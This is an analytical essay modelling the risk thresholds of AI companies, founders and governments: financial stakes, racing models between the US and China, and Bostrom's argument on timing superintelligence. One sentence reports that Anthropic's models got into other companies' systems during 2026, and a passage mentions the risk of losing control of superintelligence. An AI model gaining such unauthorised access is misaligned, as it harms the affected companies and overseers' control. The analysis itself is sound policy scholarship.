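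A short pause would not bankrupt Anthropic. It had $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June and expected almost $85 billion more from its listing and a private share sale, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). Together these would cover next year's payments three times over, even without any revenue. But the payments due by the end of 2030 average about $106 billion a year, while revenue at the third-quarter pace is $68 billion a year. Anthropic therefore needs to keep growing, and a long pause would be far more dangerous to it than a short one.

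Anthropic also has no idle chips at present. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company's third-quarter purchase of $5 billion in short-term computing power led to an operating loss of $567 million, after a profit the quarter before. Anthropic told investors that customers want more computing power than it has. Yet it spent less than a third of its computing budget on serving them in the first half of 2026, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Tom's Hardware, 2026). If it delayed a training run, it could therefore use many of the same chips to serve paying customers. For now, the commitments probably raise its threshold less than their size suggests.

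### Companies with other income

A company that sells only AI models may lose more from a delay than one with another business. Suppose a delay would cost two companies 10 each in lost model sales. The first sells only models and would have to raise money on bad terms, which would cost it another 10. The second also earns enough from advertising to pay its bills comfortably. If each would lose 180 in a catastrophe, the first company's threshold is 10 percent and the second's is about 5 percent. If the catastrophe would also destroy the second company's advertising business, worth 400, its threshold falls to 1.7 percent.

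Anthropic gets nearly all of its revenue from AI. OpenAI is in much the same position, but it has not published a prospectus, so outsiders know less about its finances. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $40 billion in the summer of 2026, compared with $65 billion for Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times (2026). Its Stargate project is a $500 billion plan for data centers, but OpenAI expects to share the cost with SoftBank, Oracle and the investment firm MGX, so the plan is not comparable with Anthropic's contractual debts.

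Google and Meta have much more income from other businesses. According to their annual reports for 2024, advertising brought in about $265 billion of Alphabet's $350 billion in revenue and $161 billion of Meta's $165 billion. Cloud computing brought Alphabet another $43 billion. This income does not cover everything, since both companies are now seeking outside money for data centers, but neither depends on revenue from its next model to pay its staff.

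A company may also hurry to protect its other income. People can ask a chatbot questions that they would once have typed into Google, so a rival's better model may threaten Google's advertising income. Suppose the second company in the example would lose 30 in advertising income if a rival succeeded, and thinks the rival has an even chance of taking the step. Its threshold is then 7.9 percent, compared with 3.3 percent if its advertising income were safe. Google may therefore be more willing to proceed than its comfortable finances suggest, while Meta, whose social networks face a less direct threat from chatbots, may find waiting easier.

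A developer that owns a cloud business has less reason to race its rivals, because it also earns money when they do well. For example, Anthropic has agreed to spend $111 billion on Google's computing services, so Google gains more from Anthropic's success than it would if the two companies only competed.

xAI's owner, SpaceX, now has the same kind of income. Anthropic agreed to pay it up to $120.5 billion through 2029 for computing power, or about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is available. SpaceX also sells rocket launches and satellite internet, so it could survive if xAI's own models failed. The Business Times' *Safer AI through more powerful models?* contrasts its loss of $4.2 billion over 2024 and 2025 with Anthropic's loss of more than $50 billion. The comparison is misleading, though, because about $40 billion of Anthropic's loss was an accounting charge caused by the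 rise in its own value.

### What an incident costs a leader

A successful company has customers and a reputation to lose. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (2026) reports that nearly 12,000 organizations each spend at least $100,000 a year with Anthropic. Suppose a serious incident, such as a large cyberattack by one of a company's models, led its customers to cut their spending by a fifth for a year. At its third-quarter revenue pace, Anthropic would lose about $14 billion, while a start-up with annual revenue of $100 million would lose $20 million. If a risky step would bring each company $1 billion, Anthropic's threshold would be about 7 percent and the start-up's about 98 percent.

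This gives a leader a strong reason to be careful, but part of the damage may come from other companies' mistakes. According to KSAT's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (2026), Anthropic warns in its filing that a serious incident at any frontier developer could harm the whole industry's reputation and bring sweeping regulation. If half of the $14 billion would be lost whoever caused the incident, and a rival was certain to take the same risk anyway, Anthropic could avoid only the other half by refraining. Its threshold would then rise from 7 to about 13 percent.

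Customers may also be more forgiving than these figures imply. Anthropic has admitted that its models got into other companies' systems during 2026, and its revenue has continued to grow quickly. The incidents were small compared with the disasters described in its filing, so they don't show how customers would react to a major incident. But if companies learn that minor incidents cost them little, concern for their reputations will restrain them less.

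## Estimating what government backing adds

Anthropic warns its investors about sweeping regulation, but governments also buy from AI companies, help them get chips and electricity, and sometimes punish them for holding back. How far such backing moves a developer's threshold depends on its form as well as its size. (All figures for Developers A and B, and for their countries, are invented.)

### What a state can change

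Developer B stands to gain 5 or lose 95, and its threshold with no rivals is 5 percent. The table shows what happens if a government uses the same sum, 5, in different ways.

| Government's policy | Gain | Loss | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| No backing | 5 | 95 | 5% |
| Pays B 5 if the step succeeds | 10 | 95 | 9.5% |
| Pays 5 of B's loss after a catastrophe | 5 | 90 | 5.3% |
| Pays B 5 for taking the step, whatever the result | 10 | 90 | 10% |
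| Fines B 5 for refraining | 10 | 90 | 10% |

A grant of 5 for proceeding and a fine of 5 for refraining have the same effect, because each makes proceeding better by 5 than refraining, however the step turns out. B's gain and loss add up to 100, so every unit of grant or fine raises its threshold by one percentage point. At a 10 percent risk, a fine of more than 5 would make B proceed, and a fine of more than 8 would make A proceed too.

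Covering 5 of B's loss of 95 does little. The government would have to cover half the loss to match the effect of the success bonus. At a 10 percent risk, that guarantee would cost taxpayers 4.75 on average, about the same as the 4.5 for the bonus. But politicians may find the guarantee easier to promise, because the government pays only after a disaster. Loan guarantees, rescues and legal protection all work this way. None of them can compensate for extinction, since nobody would be left to pay or be paid.

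Help that B would receive whether or not it proceeds, such as a general tax credit for research, does not change how proceeding compares with refraining. It may still make proceeding affordable, as a chip supplier does.

A government can also make a developer lose something if a foreign rival succeeds, for instance by offering a long contract that ends if another country takes the lead. Suppose B would lose 20 this way, so the rival payoff, R, is −20. If B thinks a foreign rival has an even chance of taking the step, its threshold rises to 24 percent, from 9.5 percent with no such loss. If B expects no rival to proceed, the possible loss does not affect its threshold.

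### Why governments care who is ahead

Joseph Grieco, a political scientist, argued in *Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation* (1988) that states care about how they compare with others as well as about what they get, because a partner today may be an enemy later. He put this in a formula:

U = V − k × (W − V)

Here V is a state's own payoff, W is the other state's payoff, and k measures how much the state minds a gap between them.

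Suppose B's government has B's stakes and a k of 1, and that its rival would also gain 5 from success. B's success is then worth 10 to the government instead of 5, because the country also pulls ahead by 5. The rival's success is worth −5 to the government instead of 0. A catastrophe that hurts both countries equally is still a loss of 95, since it leaves no gap between them. Because concern for relative gains adds weight to winning but not to a shared disaster, the government's threshold rises from 5 to 9.5 percent if no rival will proceed, and from 9.5 to 20.8 percent if a rival has an even chance of proceeding.

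Duncan Snidal showed in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* (1991) that concern about relative gains obstructs cooperation most when there are only two states. Suppose a deal would bring one state 2 and its partner 3, and the first state cares only about how its gains compare with those of other states. With no other states, it refuses because it would fall behind by 1. If a third state is outside the deal, the first state falls 1 behind its partner but moves 2 ahead of the outsider, so its position improves on average and it accepts. The deal becomes more attractive to it as the number of outsiders grows.

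Snidal's argument is less reassuring about AI than about trade. The frontier companies are nearly all in the United States or China, so each government mostly compares itself with one other. The argument also applies less well to restraint than to deals that create wealth. If two states each give up a gain of 2 by pausing, neither falls behind the other, but both lose 2 relative to any state that carries on. Having more rivals therefore makes it easier for states to share the benefits of AI but harder for any two of them to pause.

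Robert Powell's *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (1991) traced the concern to the threat of force. In his model, states care about a rival's gains when the rival could use them to win a war with acceptable losses. The same states can cooperate when the losses from fighting would be too high to make war worthwhile. R for a nuclear-armed government should therefore depend on whether it thinks a rival's AI could overcome its deterrent, since a rival that only sold better software would do it far less harm.

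### Races between two governments

Abraham and colleagues, whose report on the AGI race appeared earlier, assume that two countries choose simultaneously between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that gives less attention to safety. One of them is certain to build AGI. The first to do so receives A and the other receives B, and both pay a cost, c, if either accelerates. If only one country accelerates, the careful one still finishes first with probability x, which is below one half. Abraham and colleagues find that the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if

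(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > c

Suppose first place is worth 100 to a country, second place is worth 40, and a careful country has a 30 percent chance of beating an accelerating one. If one country accelerates while the other does not, its chance of coming first rises from 50 to 70 percent, a gain worth 12. Both countries therefore accelerate if the shared cost of accelerating is below 12. If the cost is higher, they can keep to the slower pace, provided each trusts the other to do the same.

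The report treats the two countries as identical and leaves unequal payoffs for later work, but its formula can handle them. Suppose the difference between first and second place is 60 for one country and 20 for the other, and the shared cost is 8. The first country gains 12 by accelerating, so it will accelerate whatever the other does. The second gains 4, which is less than the cost, so it would prefer that both hold back. But once the first accelerates, the second faces the cost either way, so it accelerates too. The country that cares more about winning therefore sets the pace for both, as Developer C does among companies.

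In a separate version of the model, the race can last many rounds, with a fixed chance of AGI in each, and the countries also earn something from ordinary AI along the way. If a country gains 12 from accelerating but loses 8 by doing so, the careful pace can last if the country earns enough extra in the meantime. It needs an extra 0.44 per round if AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving in each round, and 4 if the chance is 50 percent. An agreement that holds while AGI seems far off may therefore fail as AGI approaches, even if neither country's view of the danger has changed.

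Abraham and colleagues assume that governments guide the choices of their companies. That is a strong assumption for the United States, where private developers decide when to train and release models. The assumption also means that the result describes a government's incentives, which affect a developer only through contracts, orders or penalties.

### What rival governments know about each other

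*Racing to the Precipice* assumed that the team with the best performance always wins. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) let luck affect who wins. A parameter called decisiveness determines how reliably a small lead in performance produces a win. Otherwise, their two states face the same choice between speed and safety, and enmity again measures how much each minds the other's success.

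Government backing can matter a great deal when the race is highly decisive. Suppose the leader is ahead by 0.1 in capability, an advantage worth as much as a tenth of all possible precautions. If both states have an enmity of 0.05, as Developer B does when a rival's success causes it no loss, the leader takes every precaution. If each state instead regards a rival's success as a loss of 45 on B's scale, enmity rises to 0.5. The formulas of Emery-Xu and colleagues give the leader a safety level of only 0.2 in that case, which means an 80 percent chance of disaster.

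When luck plays a larger part, cutting corners gives less advantage and both states are more careful. Luck also changes the effect of spying. Armstrong and colleagues had found that a race between bitter enemies is more dangerous if each knows the other's capability. In an example with an enmity of 0.9, Emery-Xu and colleagues find this only when a lead of 0.1 would win more than about 65 percent of the time. When such a lead would win less often, knowledge makes the race safer, because states that learn they are far apart in capability compete less.

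A government can also race against a lead that does not exist. In the late 1950s, Soviet leaders boasted of mass-producing long-range missiles, and the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The bluff was meant to discourage the Americans, but it encouraged them. Emery-Xu and colleagues recount that the United States had 40 such missiles by 1961, when it learned that the Soviet Union had 4. By 1965, the United States had more than 1,000.

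Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, consider states that can either deploy a technology now or wait until they understand it better. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the lagging state is not very capable, the lagging state waits unless it catches up. If they are very hostile and the lagging state is fairly close behind, it gambles on deploying early, and the danger falls if it draws level. A government that helps its own company catch up could therefore make a race safer or more dangerous, depending on how hostile the two sides are.

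*Safety Not Guaranteed* also describes how safety research can backfire. Suppose a government will accept a risk of up to 15 percent. It refuses to deploy a system with a 20 percent risk, so nobody is in danger. If researchers reduce the risk to 12 percent, the government deploys the system and everyone faces that risk. Further improvements after deployment becomes acceptable do reduce the danger.

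### Whether racing to superintelligence defeats itself

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) challenge the case for an American crash program. They accept its supporters' assumptions that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and want above all to survive. But they argue that these assumptions make racing extremely dangerous.

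China would have reason to attack an American project before it was finished, unless it did not understand the stakes, did not know about the project, or thought it could win the race itself. The first possibility contradicts the case for racing, the second is unlikely for a project so large, and the third means that an American victory is far from assured. A technology that could defeat a great power's armed forces could also destroy its makers if they lost control of it. Even if they kept control, the few people in charge could overpower their own country's institutions.

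*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) raises similar objections to the views of Leopold Aschenbrenner, one of the best-known advocates of an American lead. He seems to assume that China would not start a preventive war, and that the United States could then intimidate or disarm it without unacceptable losses. An American monopoly could also help a dictator take power in the United States.

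Katzke and Futerman allow that a government might race. In their example, the United States believes it has a 10 percent chance of losing control of superintelligence if it builds it. If it holds back, it sees a 20 percent chance that China will build it, which it considers as bad as losing control. A government that cared only about national survival would proceed. Its threshold in this case equals the probability that China goes ahead, so the United States would refrain if an agreement reduced that probability below 10 percent. It would also refrain if its own project had an additional 15 percent chance of provoking an equally disastrous war, because the combined risk of proceeding would then be 23.5 percent, above the 20 percent risk of holding back.

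They conclude that states face a trust dilemma, another name for the stag hunt described earlier. In their example, each state receives 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it receives 2 and the other receives nothing. With these payoffs, a state should hold back unless it thinks its rival is more than 89 percent likely to race. This threshold depends on the assumption that states very strongly prefer mutual restraint. If mutual restraint were worth 3 instead of 10, the threshold would fall to 50 percent.

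The argument also depends on checking what a rival is doing. Katzke and Futerman think inspectors could distinguish a superintelligence project from ordinary AI work, and that such a project would not be integrated into a country's economy. This is doubtful while companies use the same chips to train their most advanced models and to serve paying customers. To tell the difference, an inspector might have to see much that the developer or its government wanted to keep secret.

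### A government that counts its citizens' losses

So far, backing has mostly raised B's threshold. But a government may be more cautious than the company it supports, because it is responsible for everyone in the country, while the company counts only its own losses.

Suppose B's success would bring the country a gain of 25, including B's own 5, and a catastrophe would cost the country 1,000. A government that counted both in full would have a threshold of 2.4 percent when there were no rivals, about half of B's. If the government could stop B, its lower threshold would apply. The next table shows the government's threshold when another developer might take the step.

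| Value to the country of another developer's success | No chance that it proceeds | Even chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25, as from an equally good domestic company | 2.4% | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| 0 | 2.4% | 4.8% | 20% |
| −50 | 2.4% | 9.1% | 41% |
| −100 | 2.4% | 13% | 53% |

This government has no reason to hurry when the race is among its own companies, since the country benefits equally whichever one succeeds. A race with a foreign developer can quite easily change the government's decision. At a 10 percent risk and an even chance that the foreign developer proceeds, the government lets B go ahead if it thinks the rival's success would be worse than about −61, or 6 percent as bad as the catastrophe. Many officials who fear rule by a foreign power would presumably consider it worse than that.

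Government backing can push B toward accepting more risk or less. A backer that gave B a bonus of 5 for success and a penalty of 10 if a foreign rival succeeded would raise B's threshold to 24 percent, if the rival had an even chance of proceeding. A government that counted national losses and valued the rival's success at −50 would block any step with a risk above 9.1 percent. An analyst who knows only that B has government support cannot tell which case applies.

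Roussel and colleagues give the strongest formal support for the cautious case. They model two states that each either race, at a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, or pause. In one case, the states are equally capable, small differences in capability matter a great deal, and a rival's victory is worth nothing to the loser. Each state would then pause alongside a pausing rival if a catastrophe were at least 1.6 times as bad as winning was good. It would pause even while its rival raced if a catastrophe were at least 8.9 times as bad. If a rival's victory were worth 30 percent as much as winning, these thresholds would fall to 0.8 and 5.9.

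For most ordinary people, extinction would surely be more than nine times as bad as a national victory would be good. But Roussel and colleagues admit that the politicians who decide may put the next election ahead of the nation's long-term interest. Two of the paper's seven authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to prohibit superintelligence, and the paper has not been peer reviewed. Its evidence that governments take the danger more seriously comes mainly from 2023 and 2024, before President Trump revoked his predecessor's order on AI safety.

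Even a conscientious government usually doesn't count harms and benefits to foreigners. About 4 percent of the world's people live in the United States and about 17 percent in China. If a catastrophe killed everyone, a government that counted only its own citizens would leave out most of the deaths, though it would also leave out AI's benefits to other countries. Its threshold for proceeding would match the world's only if its citizens' share of the gains equaled their share of the losses.

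### The United States

In 2024, a congressional commission on China recommended a program like the Manhattan Project to build AGI, as Katzke and Futerman note. The Trump administration titled its July 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race*. In September 2026, the Associated Press reported that Trump had vowed never to "stifle" AI, although six companies had just signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls.

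These statements show what the administration wants, but its direct payments to developers have been modest. In July 2025, the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. The full amount would be little more than 1 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Contracts this small can hardly have much effect on a decision about a frontier model unless companies expect far larger ones to follow.

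The government has also declined, at least in public, to promise a rescue. In November 2025, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that a federal "backstop" could help finance chips. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, replied that there would be no federal bailout for AI, because other companies would take the place of any that failed. OpenAI then said it did not want government guarantees. Sacks's reason is sound if one company fails, but it would be less convincing if several failed together, and investors may still expect help in that case.

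If American controls on chip exports slow Chinese companies, a Chinese rival is less likely to take a given step soon, so American developers have less reason to hurry. The controls may also convince the Chinese government that the United States intends to keep China permanently behind, which would make an American success look worse to China.

### China and the dialogue with Washington

China's government announced in 2017 that it wanted the country to lead the world in AI by 2030. Its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 puts more emphasis on use, with a target of 70 percent adoption of AI agents and devices by 2027. Abraham and colleagues also cite evidence that China may care more about spreading AI through its economy than about building the most advanced models. If so, its government may have less at stake in whether it comes first or second than American officials assume.

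State money is substantial but does not dominate. China's government set up an AI investment fund of about $8 billion in January 2025. Roussel and colleagues note that Alibaba's chief executive announced more than $53 billion of spending as part of a plan for superintelligence. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that some local governments had also cut electricity bills by up to half for data centers that used Chinese chips.

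State support can also slow a developer down. Chinese officials wanted independence from American suppliers and, according to a Financial Times report of August 2025, encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on chips made by Huawei, a Chinese company. After repeated technical failures, DeepSeek went back to Nvidia's chips for training and postponed the release.

In September 2026, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the US and Chinese governments announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Axios reported that the US government called the dialogue a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and that another exchange was due by November. In its statement, the Chinese government called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

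An incident channel could keep an accident from turning into a war, which would reduce the loss from some catastrophes, but it does not commit either country to restraint. It would lower a developer's threshold only if talks made foreign restraint more likely or a foreign success less frightening. CBS News reported that Trump said around the same time that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", so a Chinese developer would have had little reason to expect American restraint.

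### The Gulf states

The United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Qatar take part mainly as investors and hosts of data centers. The Emirates aim to become a world leader in AI by 2031. MGX, an investment company backed by Abu Dhabi, has invested in OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic. Qatar's sovereign wealth fund has invested in Anthropic and xAI, and Saudi Arabia's state-owned AI company, Humain, put $3 billion into xAI in early 2026.

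A state with shares in several developers gains if any of them succeeds, so it has less reason than Washington or Beijing to fear that the wrong one will win. It still has a strong reason to want somebody to proceed. The three countries have less than 1 percent of the world's population, so they would bear a very small part of the losses from a global catastrophe, while their share of the profits could be much larger. Unless their rulers care about losses elsewhere or fear for their own lives, they probably have a higher risk threshold than the world as a whole.

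Gulf money matters most to a developer that could not pay for a step without it. In a message to staff that Wired published in July 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that Gulf investment would probably enrich dictators, but that staying at the frontier without it would be much harder. Since its stock market listing, Anthropic has had other sources of money, so no single Gulf fund could stop it by refusing to invest. The US government has more control, because data centers in the Gulf need its permission to import the most advanced chips.

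### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The clearest case of a government punishing a developer for limiting the use of its models is the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label normally meant for suppliers with ties to foreign enemies. Within hours, OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon.

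Anthropic sued and told the court that the measures could cost it billions of dollars in revenue that year. A federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures in March, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related order.

A penalty of this size could change a developer's decision about a risky step if a government imposed it for refusing. In the earlier example of a serious incident, a step would bring Anthropic $1 billion if it succeeded and cost it $14 billion if it went wrong, so the threshold was about 7 percent. The threshold would rise to 8 percent if refusing also meant losing a $200 million contract, and to 20 percent if it meant losing $2 billion in sales.

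However, the dispute was about how the military could use existing models, and nobody punished Anthropic for declining to train or release one. The company also kept its limits when the Pentagon's deadline passed, so the threat did not work as intended. Its revenue then grew by almost half between the second and third quarters, so it evidently survived the penalty, though the penalty may have slowed that growth. A smaller company that depended on government contracts would have had far more trouble refusing.

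## Counting mission and longer life as gains

Equity, revenue and government contracts explain only part of what the people who run AI companies do. Altman has no shares in OpenAI, and even the fortunes of Anthropic's founders could not justify a 10 percent risk of death to someone who only wanted to spend the money. AI company leaders mostly give other reasons, such as curing diseases or keeping AI out of worse hands. An analyst can put these reasons into the same formula as money if everything is measured in one unit, and years of life are a convenient choice.

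### Longer life

Suppose a successful step would add 20 years to everyone's life, while a catastrophe would kill everybody. Someone with 50 years left would gain 20 years from success and lose 50 in a catastrophe. If they want as many years as possible on average, the highest risk of catastrophe they would accept is 20 / 70, or 28.6 percent. For someone with 15 years left, this threshold is 20 / 35, or 57.1 percent. A person with 40 years left would accept a 10 percent risk of death for about four and a half extra years, so longer life could easily justify a risk that money could not.

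The fullest version of this argument is *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) by Nick Bostrom, who also co-wrote *The Unilateralist's Curse*. Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, rather than to Russian roulette, because about 170,000 people die every day without it. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average and that superintelligence could keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give them about 1,400 years. Under these assumptions, launching it immediately increases life expectancy if the risk of extinction is below 1 − 40 / 1,400, or about 97 percent, though he does not recommend taking a risk that high.

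The calculation treats every year as equally valuable, but few people would accept a coin toss that would either double their remaining years or kill them immediately. Bostrom therefore also tries a version in which later years count for somewhat less, using a value from health economics. This lowers the figures above from 28.6 to 22 percent, from 57.1 to 47 percent, and from 97 to 93 percent.

### When the alternative is waiting

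These thresholds are so high mainly because they compare the step with never taking it. Most people would still be alive to benefit after a short delay.

Suppose success would add centuries of life, and a year's delay would cut the risk of catastrophe from 10 to 9 percent. A 30-year-old American has roughly a 0.15 percent chance of dying in that year. Waiting gives them a 90.9 percent chance of reaching the longer life (0.9985 × 0.91), compared with 90 percent if the step goes ahead now, so they should prefer to wait. A 71-year-old has about a 2 percent chance of dying in the year. Waiting gives them an 89.2 percent chance, so they should prefer to go ahead. Waiting a year is worthwhile for a person roughly when it cuts the risk by more than their chance of dying that year. If success would add only 20 years, an even smaller cut is enough, because someone who dies while waiting loses less.

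Bostrom's main models of delay assume that everyone has the same 2.5 percent chance of dying each year, which corresponds to an average of 40 remaining years. This overstates the harm of the first years of waiting, because his own figure of 170,000 deaths a day means that only about 0.75 percent of the world's population dies each year.

The difference matters a great deal at the ages when people usually run AI companies. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 10 percent and safety research reduces it by a fifth each year. The best wait under Bostrom's basic formula is about five weeks. The same reasoning gives about seven years for a 45-year-old whose chance of dying is 0.3 percent this year and doubles every eight years, roughly the American pattern. If this person also discounted the future at 3 percent a year and expected life afterwards to be twice as good, as in another of Bostrom's models,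 the wait would fall to about a year and a half. For a middle-aged founder, then, impatience for a better life is a stronger reason to hurry than fear of dying first.

Bostrom concludes that developers should move quickly until they can build superintelligence, and then be prepared to pause for months or a few years before deploying it fully. He expects safety research to progress fastest at that stage, when researchers can study the actual system. Someone who accepted his argument might set a high risk threshold for training a model and a low one for releasing it the same week. He also lists ways a pause could backfire, such as driving the work to less careful developers or becoming permanent.

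### Whose thresholds longer life raises

Bostrom notes that the old, the sick and the poor should prefer an earlier launch than people who are comfortable and secure. By that reasoning, founders have less reason to hurry than most people, since they are rich and mostly middle-aged. Altman is 41, Amodei 43, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind 50 and Musk 55. An average American man at any of these ages has less than a 1 percent chance of dying within a year, so age can hardly explain why one of them would take a step that another would refuse.

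Political leaders are often older than the heads of the companies. Trump is 80, an age at which about 6 percent of American men die within a year, and Xi is 73. If they cared only about living longer, they would be less willing to wait than the company heads. Bostrom raises the opposite worry, that if a single authority controlled the launch and its members were always fairly young and healthy, each generation of them might prefer to wait a few more decades.

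Actual opinions don't follow age so closely. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström calls the case for accelerating AI abhorrent in present circumstances and criticizes both Bostrom and Amodei for making it. He is 58 and fears that AI will kill him before he is 65. His disagreement with Bostrom probably comes more from how dangerous he thinks AI is than from how many years he has left.

Bostrom's calculation also leaves out everyone who has not been born. In the comments on the version of *Optimal timing for superintelligence* posted on the forum LessWrong, he says he would not defend this as the correct view or as the one he holds all things considered. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, found that a risk of a few percent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity, but that selfish people who value their own survival should accept more. An individual will die within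 decades anyway, whereas humanity may have a very long future to lose. The prospect of longer life can therefore make a founder's threshold differ from the social one, even though everyone might share the benefit.

The argument has reached people who make these decisions. Clark (2026), one of Anthropic's founders, summarized it in issue 445 of his newsletter, *Import AI*. Summarizing it does not mean he endorses it, and none of the leaders named here has said publicly that he is building AI to extend his own life.

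### Being the one who builds it

Bostrom mentions "glory, profit, influence" in a note as personal reasons to hurry, but does not include them in his models. Some people in the field have been open about such motives. Altman told a Senate hearing in May 2023 that he was doing the work "because I love it". In 2015, Geoffrey Hinton, whose research underlies modern AI, said he carried on despite his fears because "the prospect of discovery is too sweet".

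Control seems to matter even to people who are already very rich. In September 2017, during negotiations among OpenAI's founders over a for-profit company, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote to Musk that his terms could give him absolute control over AGI. They said he had shown them how important control was to him, although he denied wanting it. In the same message, they asked Altman why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him. They were parties to the negotiation, so their account may be unfair, but the dispute does not seem to have been about shares alone.

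Anthropic's founders have kept control while pledging to give away most of their money. According to thezvi, they jointly hold a single share that carries 50.1 percent of the vote on ordinary matters, however many new shares the company issues. With employees' support, they can also overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that elects most of the directors. Employees receive votes on certain special matters almost entirely in proportion to the shares they pledge to charity, so pledging more can increase their influence over the company.

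An analyst could estimate how much a founder values status or control by asking how many years of life the founder would give up for it. Someone with 40 years left who would give up two to be the one who built the first superhuman AI has a gain of 2 years, a loss of 40 years and a threshold of 4.8 percent. Nobody has measured this for real founders, and people might well exaggerate if asked.

### Trusting oneself more than a rival

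Many founders also believe that AI would turn out better if they developed it themselves. In May 2015, Altman wrote to Musk that if AI was going to happen anyway, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". They founded OpenAI later that year. Anthropic has long said that if powerful AI is coming regardless, developers who focus on safety should be at the frontier. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic’s IPO pitch embraces AI’s promise and peril*, the company uses the same reasoning in its prospectus, where it argues that making AI safer requires making it more powerful and asks investors to trust its leaders.

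If a founder believes a rival would use a working AI less well, that belief changes the founder's threshold whether or not it is true. It lowers the rival payoff, R, which is negative if the founder would rather have nobody succeed than have the rival succeed. This effect is separate from Tan's saviour premium, which depends on the rival being more likely to cause a catastrophe.

The next table gives invented figures for a founder with 40 years left to live. Success adds 20 years to the founder's life whoever achieves it, and all gains and losses are in years. As before, q is the chance that a rival proceeds.

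| What the founder cares about | G | R | Threshold at q = 0 | At q = 0.5 | At q = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer life only | 20 | 20 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Longer life, and being the builder | 22 | 20 | 35% | 38% | 50% |
| Longer life, but a rival would waste half the benefit | 20 | 10 | 33% | 43% | 73% |
| Longer life, but a rival's success would be worse than none | 20 | −20 | 33% | 60% | 90% |

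All four thresholds are high because the alternative is that the founder never takes the step. With no rival, they are almost the same. In a close race, the difference between G and R matters much more and the 20 extra years matter much less, because the founder will probably receive those years anyway if the technology works. If being the builder is worth only two years of life to the founder, the threshold rises from 33 to 50 percent, and distrust of the rival raises it further. An outsider could not tell from a founder's hurry alone whether the motive was ambition or distrust.

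### Whether a mission is a private stake

A founder's mission can look like a view about the common good. Anthropic's founders write in their letter to investors that they started the company largely "to help the world realize AI’s benefits and avoid its dangers", according to KSAT. When the company listed in November 2026, Amodei spoke of his father, who died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Business Today's *Dario Amodei vows to resist business pressure on AI safety* quotes his hope that fewer families will "miss a cure by just a few years". A cure would help those families equally whichever company found it. If this is all that someone wants, they disagree with other altruists only about how best to achieve it, and the remedies for the unilateralist's curse may work.

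Skeptics reply that a mission also gives its holders standing and a reason to keep power. The Los Angeles Times column *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) points out that the phrase "Company Purpose" appears 42 times in the prospectus, while ordinary shareholders have no say in how the company is run and must trust seven founders to do the right thing. On this view, an analyst should count a mission as a stake like any other.

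Both descriptions can be true of the same person. To separate them, one can ask whether the person would be as content if another group achieved a result that was the same in every respect, including its date, its safety and who benefits. In the model, the question is whether R equals G. If a founder answers that a rival would do it worse, that is a belief about the rival, so one should ask again about a rival who would do it equally well. If the founder would still be less content, the difference is a private stake.

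Anthropic seems to ask job candidates something similar about money. Fortune (2026) describes an anonymous post by a candidate who admitted in an interview that they would not be happy if the company's stock went to zero. The question could identify candidates who care mainly about getting rich, but not those who would give up the money as long as their own company built the technology. The same is true of the founders' warning, reported in Toyo Keizai's *＜時価総額300兆円超＞アンソロピックがIPO申請* (2026), that they will sometimes make decisions that do not put profit first.

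Someone who passes the test has no private reason to be first, but can still be more willing to take risks than the public because they weigh the gains and losses differently. The founder in the first row of the table, for example, does not mind who succeeds but would accept a 33 percent risk of extinction, because the calculation gives future generations no weight.

Founders know which answer sounds better, so their actions are more informative than their words. In a 2024 essay, Amodei criticized AI leaders who talk about their mission "like a prophet leading their people to salvation", and at the listing he called the moment "bigger than any one company". His words fit someone who would pass, but the founders' voting control fits either answer, because it could protect the mission from investors who want more profit or protect the founders' own authority.

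A decision to help a rival or step aside would be better evidence. After dismissing Altman in 2023, OpenAI's board reportedly approached Amodei about replacing him and merging OpenAI with Anthropic, so its directors were apparently willing to let another group carry on the work. Amodei declined, but he could have had many reasons not to join a company in crisis.

OpenAI also made a promise of this kind in its 2018 charter, which commits it to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI first. A company that kept this promise would treat R as equal to G, at least for rivals it trusted. OpenAI has never publicly invoked the clause, and its leaders can always say that no rival is careful enough to qualify.

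## Estimating how much of the loss a developer bears

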